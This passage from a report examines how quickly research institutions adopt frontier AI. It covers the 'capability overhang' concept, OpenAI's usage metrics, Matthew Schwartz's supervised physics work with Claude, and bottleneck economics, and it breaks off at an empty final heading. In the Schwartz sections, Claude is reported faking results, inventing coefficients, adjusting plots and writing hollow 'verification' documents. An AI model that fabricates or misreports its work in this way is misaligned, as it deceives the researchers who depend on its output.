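# Capability Overhang in Science: How Quickly Research Institutions Can Use Frontier AI

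## What capability overhang means in scientific research

Capability overhang is the gap between what available AI systems can do and what their users do with them. The term began in writing about the future of AI. Since early 2026, technology companies have used it mainly for the slow spread of AI through ordinary work. In scientific research, the gap is relevant to how much existing tools could speed up science and how long laboratories, universities and journals will take to use them.

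The Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a joint center of Harvard and the Smithsonian, employs more than 600 people and has a group, AstroAI, that applies machine learning to astronomy. Until recently, AstroAI did not use chatbots, and its head, Cecilia Garraffo, had expected to avoid tools like ChatGPT. Then stories of sudden progress spread through the center. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) recounts one about Garraffo's colleague Alyssa Goodman, who wanted to know how the spiral arms of a distant galaxy move. For years, her group could not separate that motion from patterns that the spin and geometry of our own Galaxy left in the data. She asked ChatGPT and had the answer in a few minutes. Her group planned several papers on the resulting data, which she rated as the best map of its kind by a factor of 100.

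We don't know when a model first became able to solve Goodman's problem, so the delay may have been weeks or more than a year. Garraffo, by contrast, asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of spacetime around a rotating black hole, in a theory of gravity that modifies Einstein's, and both failed. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper that, on a close reading, only restated existing ideas. There was no overhang on that problem in spring 2026 because the models couldn't solve it. The size of the gap depends on the task and the date, so researchers in the same building can face a large gap on one problem and none on another.

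### Origins of the term

The oldest use of "overhang" in AI concerns computing hardware. In *Hard Takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's account of a talk with Carl Shulman, explains the reasoning. If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, the first such system will need about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find them, existing machines can run many copies at once, or one copy very fast. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang".

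Later definitions differ in emphasis. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* focuses on the machines that people could turn over to AI as soon as the software exists, while LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* focuses on new algorithms that use existing machines far more efficiently. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use several definitions, and recommends avoiding the term or defining it every time.

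Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, applied the term to AI models themselves in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2022). He was commenting on a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, from arithmetic to college medicine, which are poor in small language models and improve abruptly in larger ones. Researchers knew about these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and Clark concluded that models were "far more capable than we think". He made the same point about GPT-4 in March 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do at release, and that users would spend years finding out.

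The meaning now current in business dates from January 2026, when OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared what AI tools can do with what a typical user does with them. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said the concept kept coming up that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos (Estrada, 2026, *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*). In this sense of the term, the abilities are already known, because companies demonstrate them and tests measure them, but most people seldom use them.

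OpenAI has also defined capability overhang slightly differently, in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The difference between use and value matters considerably in science. A laboratory that gives every suitable task to AI but must wait a year for its mice to age has no gap in use and a large gap in value. If both gaps counted as overhang, that wait would look like a failure to adopt AI. This report therefore uses the term only for the gap in use, meaning abilities that people know about but don't use. Whether fuller use would produce more science is a separate question.

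### Drawing out what a model can do

The hidden abilities that worried Clark still contribute to the gap in use, because scientists cannot use an ability that nobody has drawn out. Drawing out an ability through settings, tools and prompting is called elicitation. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz asked several leading models to carry out a research project in December 2025, and all of them failed at first, with Claude repeatedly faking results. He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 through the work as he would a second-year graduate student. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz counts more than 110 drafts on the way to a publishable paper in theoretical physics, which took two weeks instead of the year he would normally expect. A physicist who gave up after the first attempt could reasonably have concluded that the models were incapable of the work.

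Small failures of elicitation also compound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) illustrates this with nine choices that a tester makes, such as whether the model reasons before it answers. If each choice preserves 95% of the model's ability, the tester sees 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% per choice, the figure is 39%. The calculation assumes the losses are independent, but they probably overlap somewhat. For example, extra reasoning may make up for a clumsy prompt. Still, a tester who makes no serious mistake can miss much of what a model can do.

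A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date, so which models qualify changes over time. Claude Opus 4.5 was a frontier model when Schwartz used it but is not one now. Most frontier models are reasoning models, language models that use extra computation to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Unlike a chatbot, an agent carries out tasks of many steps across several programs. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* gives the example of an agent that can pull files from email, query a laboratory's electronic notebook and generate a report, all from one instruction. A coding agent writes and runs code with little supervision, which matters in science because so much analysis and simulation is done in code.

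Specialised models each do one scientific job. The best known, AlphaFold 2, predicts the shapes of proteins. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) inventories more than 2,600 of these models and finds that scientists use them alongside general language models. The specialised models supply predictions, data and classifications within a field, while the language models help with general analysis, code and manuscripts.

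In late 2026, a frontier system can search the literature, write and debug analysis code, fit models to data, work through long calculations in theoretical physics under expert supervision, and draft the resulting paper. AI has also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Errors and fabrications are still common enough that expert supervision is necessary. Physical experiments still need people or robots to carry them out, but AI systems have begun to connect to automated laboratories. In March 2026, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service in which a scientist describes an experiment in plain language and an AI agent quotes a price for running it in an automated laboratory.

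### From access to results

Several steps separate a model's release from a scientific result. Scientists first need access to the model. Uptake is whether they then use it at all, and depth of use is how much of its ability they use, from asking single questions to delegating work with many steps. Institutions may then reorganise research around it, and better or faster results may follow. A gap can open at any step, even if the earlier ones succeeded.

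Anyone can open a chatbot, but the strongest models usually cost money. A March 2026 survey of 10,480 researchers in 117 countries and regions found that 45.4% used their main AI tool for free, 41.3% paid for it themselves, and only 11.1% had an institution that paid. The Japanese series *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, on how AI will change the lives of biology researchers, reports these figures. Free plans tend to limit access to the best models, so many people who count as AI users may rarely use a frontier system.

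At the uptake stage, AstroAI's long abstention shows that even machine-learning specialists can leave a tool unused. Scientists may also use tools without their institutions noticing. *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools* (Buntz, 2026) reports that 45% of the 150 scientists surveyed by Sapio Sciences, a laboratory software company, used public AI tools through personal accounts. The sample is small and the company has a product to sell, but the finding suggests that uptake can't be judged from an employer's list of approved software.

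How much of a model's capability scientists use is harder to see than how many scientists use it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Someone who polishes English sentences with a frontier model every day is a regular user but may be using very little of its capability.

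Individuals can also use AI deeply without its use spreading across their organization. Most large drug companies have a company-wide AI platform, but "AI is just not used enterprise-wide", says Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, in *Why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact* (Buntz, 2026). *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) hypothesizes that institutions with moderate AI capability, rather than the highest, get the largest returns in citations, because they know enough to use AI properly and remain close to the problems and standards of their field.

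An institution can also change its research practices without producing better science. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, which suggests that scientists now generate ideas faster than they can test them. Career incentives may contribute to the problem. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* summarises work by the sociologist James Evans and co-authors, who found that AI, including older kinds of machine learning, helps the careers of the scientists who use it more clearly than it helps science as a whole.

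The overhang changes over time, and it can grow even when use is rising. If capability starts at 100 on a common scale and doubles every year, while use starts at 50 and grows by half every year, then after two years capability is at 400 and use is at about 112. Use has more than doubled, but the gap has grown from 50 to almost 290. Something similar may be happening in science. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* describes near-exponential growth in scientists' use of AI models for well over a decade, across nearly all fields, but even that kind of growth does not establish whether science is keeping up. The gap can also close without anybody adapting faster, if capability stalls and use catches up. Since no agreed scale measures both capability and use, people can look at the same usage figures and disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

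### What institutions would have to change

Scientific institutions are the bodies that organise or judge research, and each kind has to adapt to AI differently. A university would have to pay for strong models, decide what staff may do with them, and rethink how it trains students. Training is the most difficult of these, because graduate students may acquire their judgement in the tedious work that AI now takes over, as Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist whom Sokol quotes, argues. A department could therefore raise its output today and have fewer competent scientists later. A laboratory faces more immediate choices about which tasks to delegate, who checks the output, and whose idea to test next.

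Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol that submissions have surged since language models became popular and that reviewers are harder to find. He fears that editors will have to fall back on "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". Funders face a similar problem, since astronomers now use AI to write proposals for telescope time and to do a first reading of their peers' proposals. If a polished proposal takes almost no effort to write, funders can learn very little about the applicant from its polish. Funders would also have to decide whether to pay for models, or for the experiments and staff that test the models' suggestions.

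Drug companies are converging on a rule that a person must review anything a language model drafts before it goes to a regulator, Baber told R&D World. The rule is prudent, but it means a submission can go out only as fast as people can read it. To change that, regulators would have to decide what other kind of checking they will accept.

### Three views of the gap

OpenAI and others who see slow adoption as the main constraint think that AI already has the abilities, and that a lack of licences, training and habit is holding science back. Others think that experiments, checking and organisation set the pace whatever AI can do. Hall describes this pattern in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, where researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. Still others doubt that the gap is as large as test scores suggest. They can point to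 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that the relationship between AI models' performance on benchmarks, the standard tests, and in the real world remains poorly understood.

Each of the three views could be right in some fields, since theorists and experimental biologists, for example, are held up by different things. But the views lead to different expectations. If adoption is the constraint, laboratories that use AI deeply should produce more findings than similar laboratories, as well as more drafts and time savings. If experiments and checking are the constraint, these laboratories should accumulate untested ideas and unread output, and fields where answers are easy to check should speed up first. If test scores overstate what the models can do, skilled scientists who have the best systems and take as much care over elicitation as Schwartz did should still find that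 the models fail at much of their ordinary work.

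## The view that slow adoption is the main constraint

The case that AI can already do much more than scientists ask of it begins with jobs that it did well once somebody asked.

Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is an early step in drug design, and it has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models attempted 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% today. Anthropic was testing its own models, and it compared their results with a general figure, not with the results of specialists working on the same targets. A protein that binds also needs much more work before it can become a drug. Even so, a laboratory that still spends months on each target could probably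 go faster with tools that are already available.

More ordinary jobs also wait longer than they need to. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, a desktop program that runs analyses on a scientist's own computer. That day, a University of Virginia researcher gave it a small data project that had been waiting for well over a year. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) reports that the program worked alone for a couple of hours and got some of the job wrong at the first attempt, but the researcher still considered it a step change.

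### How OpenAI measured the gap

In its January 2026 report, OpenAI tried to measure this unused ability. Language models produce text in small chunks called tokens, and reasoning models produce extra tokens while they work through a problem. OpenAI counted these reasoning tokens for each user and called the total "thinking capabilities". Harder questions usually make a model reason for longer, so the count should roughly indicate how demanding a user's requests are. The company limited this part of the study to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

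The typical power user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Power users therefore seem to send somewhat more than twice as many messages, and their messages also take more work to answer. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, which may better indicate how far use can go.

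OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. That ranking is hard to interpret, because a $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it there may be unusually keen users. The ranking also doesn't measure how well each country's laboratories use AI.

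Price can't fully explain light use. Employers pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, yet 19% of the people who used it at least once a month had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. OpenAI therefore distinguishes access from "agency", the ability and incentive to use AI in real work.

### Schwartz's argument that models and scientists are mismatched

OpenAI's remedy is for people to use AI more and for harder tasks. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, thinks scientists also use it on the wrong problems. He formed this view through two projects, starting with the supervised calculation of December 2025.

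That calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that worked there. He chose the problem because he was confident that he could solve it himself and check every step. He gave Claude only text prompts and never edited a file. With help from two rival models, Claude drew up a plan of 102 tasks, then worked through them and wrote a summary of each so that it could look up earlier results.

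By the end of the third day, Schwartz had a 20-page draft that looked professional, but its central formula was wrong. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm where the problem was, but once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it. Claude also couldn't identify which standard checks to run on its results. When Schwartz named a check, Claude finished it in about five minutes, while a student who had to learn the method might have taken two weeks.

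Claude therefore had most of the technical ability the paper required, but needed an expert to tell it where to apply that ability. In *The final few feet*, Karthik Duraisamy (2026) argues that many scientists pay too little attention to this way of working with a model. Harvard FAS reports that panellists at Harvard described using AI to speed up research as much as tenfold, but the systems still need close expert supervision.

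Schwartz found the collaboration exhausting because he had to correct Claude's prose sentence by sentence and keep pulling it back from dead ends. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the different approach he tried over the following summer. He borrows the term "impedance mismatch" from physics, where it refers to two systems that each work well but are poorly matched. Scientists tend to treat a model like a human collaborator. Anthropic says, in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, that this isn't currently the best way to draw out its scientific strengths. Claude knows something about almost every field, codes fluently and reads papers very quickly, but Schwartz found it no help with deep conceptual questions. So he looked for "Claude-shaped" problems, which need those strengths and don't depend on answering such questions.

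He began by asking Claude to combine methods from several of his own papers and from related research in a single framework. Some of the methods existed as programs in four different languages, and others only as descriptions in papers. Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about 20 minutes, although the original code had taken him weeks, and told him about a better algorithm that he hadn't known. Reproducing a published result is easier than finding it because the answer is already known, so the 20 minutes are good evidence about coding but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

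### BootLoops and the forest

The framework grew into BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculation that a language model operates. Many of them deal with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict the outcome of particle collisions and which are often extremely hard to solve. The model plans a calculation, runs the programs and reads their output, but the programs compute every number (Schwartz, 2026, *BootLoops*). This removes one of the main dangers of the December project, in which Claude invented coefficients and adjusted plots. If no existing program fits a problem, the model writes a new one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the collection. The Feynman integrals alone required roughly a hundred new programs.

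BootLoops is valuable mainly because it carries methods between fields, and none of the methods is new on its own. Biologists comparing possible evolutionary trees usually use random sampling to estimate an integral called the Bayesian evidence, which measures how well each tree accounts for the data. For some common kinds of data, this integral is mathematically the same as a Feynman integral, so physicists' techniques can often calculate it exactly. Few people know both fields well enough to notice this, but a language model can make the connection. Schwartz calls BootLoops a collection of tools that people would use if they knew of them, which is close to a definition of overhang.

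The results so far are mostly in physics. BootLoops has computed 30 complex integrals, 15 of which nobody had calculated before, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. The BootLoops paper explains how the calculation would work for most of the tool's other applications but reports no results for them.

The best-documented application outside physics is in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory ignores the differences between tree species and explains the changing mix of species in a forest by chance births, deaths and migration. In 2005, Rampal Etienne wrote an equation for testing the theory against tree counts, but it needed too much computation to use at scale. Schwartz asked Claude to look for problems beyond physics, and it came across Etienne's. Using tree counts from Panama's Barro Colorado Island, Claude and BootLoops found that the species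 mix was changing at 4.5 times the pace neutral theory allows.

*The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Nicholas Zinner, 2026) recounts how Schwartz took this result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist and an expert on the theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but expected many ecologists to meet it with "a shrug", because they already knew, less precisely, that chance alone was too slow to match a real forest. He suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying the remainder, which might reveal the effects of competition, selection and differences between species. The two then built a model along those lines.

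This is good evidence that abilities go unused. The equation was about 20 years old, and ecologists could have had the exact calculation sooner if one of them had known the right methods from physics. But they wouldn't have gained much from it until O'Dwyer changed the question. Zinner reports that Schwartz had a similar experience in almost every project outside physics, partly because Claude favoured old and highly cited debates. Schwartz can tell when Claude exaggerates a result in his own field, but in unfamiliar fields he tends to agree with it. A scientist who follows his example will need a specialist like O'Dwyer for each new field, and AI doesn't give those specialists more time.

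### Objections to the case

A count of reasoning tokens includes wasted computation. Schwartz's December paper took 36 million tokens of all kinds, some of which went on faked plots and "verification" documents that verified nothing. A better-run project might have used fewer. OpenAI also defines the overhang as a gap between ability and use, but its sevenfold figure compares some users with others. If every subscriber used ChatGPT only to correct spelling, the ratio would be close to one and the overhang would be very large. OpenAI acknowledges that its proxy doesn't measure the limit of what the tools can do.

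The best reply is that a low count is more informative than a high one. A model that hardly reasons couldn't produce a calculation like Schwartz's, so subscribers who use very few reasoning tokens can't be getting that kind of work from it. Neither can people who have never opened the data-analysis tool. I accept this as evidence that abilities go unused, but it doesn't show that using them would be worthwhile.

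George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, states in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that the differences between countries already translate into productivity gains, but OpenAI's evidence for this is thin. In the survey of 9,000 workers in the report behind his post, those who used more advanced features also reported saving more time. The features may have saved the time, but people whose work suits AI would be more likely both to use the features and to save time with them.

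OpenAI also sees only what people do in its own products, so a physicist who tidies up emails in ChatGPT and runs calculations in Claude would look like a light user. The company replies that its figures are conservative because they leave out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and people who connect to its models through their own software. That is a fair point about the most intensive users, but it doesn't address work done in other companies' products.

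OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion, because heavier use brings in revenue, and Osborne's post goes on to advertise the company's programmes for governments. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* adds that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans that cost up to $20,000 a month, and would need much better agents to justify such prices. This motive doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who have nothing to sell. Schwartz only partly qualifies, because although his toolkit is free, open source and usable with any model, he has been a visiting researcher at Anthropic, which published both of his essays. Logs of what working scientists ask AI to do would be better evidence than either his experience or a count of tokens.

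The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, attributes the same gap to the product. Talk of a capability gap seems to him "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that OpenAI hasn't yet built something that most people need. He notes that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day, and that only 5% of users pay. A better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask a chatbot this week. They may not know where to start, or a chatbot may be the wrong tool for their work. In slides from May 2026, Evans (2026) calls chat a terrible interface and argues that general use needs apps.

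Evans's figures cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about laboratories. He was also less certain in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, where he allowed that the gap might be just a matter of time. If he is right about chatbots, the models' abilities still go unused, but users are not to blame, and the companies have to fix the problem with better software. OpenAI partly agrees. Its head of product, Fidji Simo, writes in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leading company will be the one that turns research into useful products. BootLoops fits this diagnosis well, because the improvement from one problem to the next comes from the software around the model, while the model stays the same.

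However, better software can only help up to the limit of the model's ability. RJ Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that scientists who tried Claude Science praised many of its features but thought its reasoning needed work. When the model's reasoning is the problem, a better product has no unused ability to draw on.

### What the view predicts

If adoption is the main constraint, then training, access and better tools should raise scientific output quickly, even without new models. A university can buy accounts in a day and teach a course in a week. Laboratories that do most of their work on computers should then finish more analyses within months, and more papers should follow. *AI for human agency* goes further, listing rapid scientific advancement among the outcomes OpenAI expects from AI.

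The possible causes of slow adoption lead to different predictions. If scientists mainly lack access, paid accounts should be enough. The Enterprise figures are a reason to doubt that, since many of those users left important tools untouched even though somebody else was paying. If scientists lack skill, those with training should get more done than untrained colleagues with the same model. If Schwartz and Evans are right, tools built for particular kinds of work should help more than lessons in using a chatbot.

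Schwartz's record doesn't show which of these matters most. He went from one paper in December to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months of the following summer, but by then he had changed his method and Claude had improved. A university could separate the two effects with a year-long trial in which all the laboratories that apply use the same model, but only half receive tools and training. It would have to count findings that specialists accept, because drafts are now very easy to produce. Schwartz's total by that standard is still unknown, since all 36 manuscripts were still being explored and verified in October.

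## The view that experiments, checking and organisation set the pace

Schwartz and Claude drafted manuscripts faster than they could verify them. People who hold the second view expect the same throughout science. They accept that AI can do a lot of research work and that scientists could use it more. But they think the stages that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast a project can go, so even full use would bring modest gains.

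In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the genomics researcher Ran Blekhman lists those stages for biomedical laboratories. He says a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no meaningful result until the animals have aged. Committees must approve work on people and animals, lawyers must agree terms for sharing data, and journals must find reviewers. Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of this.

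### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI takes over a share s of the work and does it a times faster. The remaining work still takes 1 − s, and AI's part now takes s/a, so the whole project takes 1 − s + s/a. A team that used to finish one project in that unit of time now finishes

1 / (1 − s + s/a)

projects. Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law.

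If AI does 40% of the work and is ten times as fast as a person, output rises by a factor of 1.56. At a hundred times as fast the factor is 1.66, and at unlimited speed it is 1.67. Going from ten to a hundred times as fast adds only 6% to output. Widening the range of tasks helps more. An AI that is only ten times as fast but does half the work raises output by a factor of 1.82, more than an AI with unlimited speed that does 40%.

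| Speed of AI compared with a person | AI does 20% of the work | 40% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.82 |
| 10 times | 1.22 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 5.26 |
| 100 times | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 9.17 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 10.00 |

The answer depends heavily on whether s refers to calendar time or working hours. Blekhman uses calendar time. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of a project's duration, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. But a biologist who is waiting for mice to age can work on something else. If AI frees 40% of the biologist's working hours, the laboratory might run up to two-thirds more projects, as long as the animal house has room for them, although each project would take almost as long as before.

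The formula also leaves out any work that AI creates. If checking AI's output takes a tenth of the project's original time, the ceiling in the 40% case falls from 1.67 to 1.43. If it takes four-tenths, the gain disappears. Checking can take a lot of time when most of the output is wrong. Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* describes Google DeepMind's March 2026 analysis of 200 candidate solutions from Aletheia, its mathematical research agent. Only 6.5% were meaningfully correct, so a mathematician would have had to read about 15 to find a good one. Newer models should do better. Computers can also check a proof if someone writes it in a suitable formal language, but nobody has a comparable way to check a claim about the cause of a disease.

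### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, which is too strict for most research because a laboratory can sometimes do more analysis to make up for a shortage of experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, relaxes the assumption with a parameter, θ, that sets how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. At θ = 1, total output is the ordinary average of the tasks, so a large enough gain on any one of them can raise output by any amount. As θ falls, the weaker tasks count for more. At θ = −1, output is the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, output then rises only to 2.

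Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also lets the laboratory move money from tasks that AI has made cheap to tasks that remain expensive. The gain in output is then

(1 − s + s/a^b)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1),

and s is the share of research spending that goes on the improved tasks. As θ falls towards minus infinity, b approaches 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At θ = −1, unlimited speed on 40% of spending multiplies output by about 2.8, where Amdahl's law gives 1.7.

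Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about how AI combines with experiments. Jones also gives an example from economics, his own field. Inverting one large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

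Jones starts with the share of research spending, about a third, that goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything that third pays for, research would go 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. But much of the money pays for buildings, microscopes and materials. If AI could improve only half of what that third buys, research would go 1.44 times as fast. Automating tasks that people now do would bring much larger gains. With unlimited ability at all machine tasks, automating a quarter of the human ones raises the factor to 4, and automating 90% raises it to 225. Jones therefore expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. He notes that AlphaFold did one part of drug design far better than people could, but did not greatly speed up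 the rest.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones of Stanford and Tonetti (2026), applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything back "weak links", and use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one task can make up for another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task gives unlimited output overall, but if it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output. They use 0.3, partly because the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what one would expect when something becomes abundant while its complements stay scarce.

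With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. The figure is so low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so people whose work AI takes over contribute nothing elsewhere. If all the resources AI released could move freely to the remaining tasks, Benjamin Jones's formula would give a gain of nearly 80% for the same σ. Laboratories probably fall between these cases. A graduate student who no longer has to write analysis code can learn to run experiments, but a senior computational biologist may not want to.

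Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth when AI helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation and then more ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and then explodes, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In the model, weak links therefore delay rapid growth but don't necessarily prevent it.

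These results depend on the strong assumptions that the set of tasks never changes, that people never take back an automated task, and that each new idea raises productivity across all tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti built their historical record of automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call heroic. When they halve the resulting automation rates, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The evidence that weak links exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the dates in the simulations.

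### Adoption at the speed of people

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's effects to arrive over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for large effects. It means that AI has to spread as those did. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users try them, and then people and organisations adapt. Benchmarks measure progress only at the first stage.

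Early users have to work out what a tool is good for, what can go wrong and how to avoid it. Adaptation takes longest, according to an O'Reilly account of the stages, because whole industries and sometimes laws have to change. Narayanan's slides include an early US estimate that 40% of adults were using generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since, but the number of users can still greatly overstate how much their work has changed.

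In science, much of the work of adapting to AI is tedious, and universities give little credit for it when they hire or promote. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites an effort to make nine files from a cancer-imaging archive compatible. It took 329.5 hours over six months and found only 41 data fields that three or more of the files shared. No model could learn from the combined data until someone had done this work.

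In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they review, held steady or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox and suspect that overproduction is partly to blame. When there are more papers than scientists can read, they turn to work that is already famous, and unfamiliar ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also judge scientists on papers and grants, which favours safe projects. AI strengthens both pressures by making papers easier to produce. It may also spread mistakes, since peer reviewers seldom examine code. Older kinds of machine learning had already introduced errors into more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

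Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats their comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. He cites an estimate that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. By Amdahl's law, an AI that did all of it instantly would multiply output by 1.8. But grant applicants compete for a fixed amount of money. In Britain, about 19% of applications to the main public research funder succeed. If every applicant used AI to submit twice as many, the success rate would fall below 10% and the reviewers would have twice as much to read.

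The case that AI slows science is weaker than the case that bottlenecks limit AI's benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that every measure of progress is flawed, and one measure they use does not count AlphaFold as a disruptive advance. Progress could also have lagged behind the number of papers because problems got harder, and publishing more papers would not make them harder or easier. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that researchers can use the tools that produce errors to look for them. Their argument is more convincing as a warning about what universities and funders reward.

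### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The electrification of factories is the best-known precedent for a long delay followed by large gains. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, shafts and belts carried power from one big engine to the machines, so builders stacked the floors around the engine and every belt ran at the same speed, as History News Network explains. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a dynamo and changed nothing else. The old buildings still worked, and replacing them would have lost money. Faster, Please's *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* dates the main change to the 1920s, when factories began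 to give each machine its own motor, which let managers lay out a factory to suit the work.

The new system used less energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers factories' greater output from the same capital and labour more important. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this redesign.

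Some laboratories have begun a similar redesign. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs with AI. To reach that speed, the company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. A university laboratory that gave its staff the same AI but still had to wait for a shared animal house would be like the factory owner who replaced only the engine.

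In other respects, laboratories differ from factories. A theorist can start using a language model immediately, without a new building, so fields that work mainly on computers needn't wait decades. Laboratories are also under less pressure to reorganise, because they can keep their grants for years by publishing steadily, whereas a factory with a bad layout lost money to better ones. Some delays in biology come from the organisms themselves. Better organisation can let a laboratory start a study of ageing in mice sooner, but it can't shorten the time the mice take to age.

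### Ways round the bottlenecks

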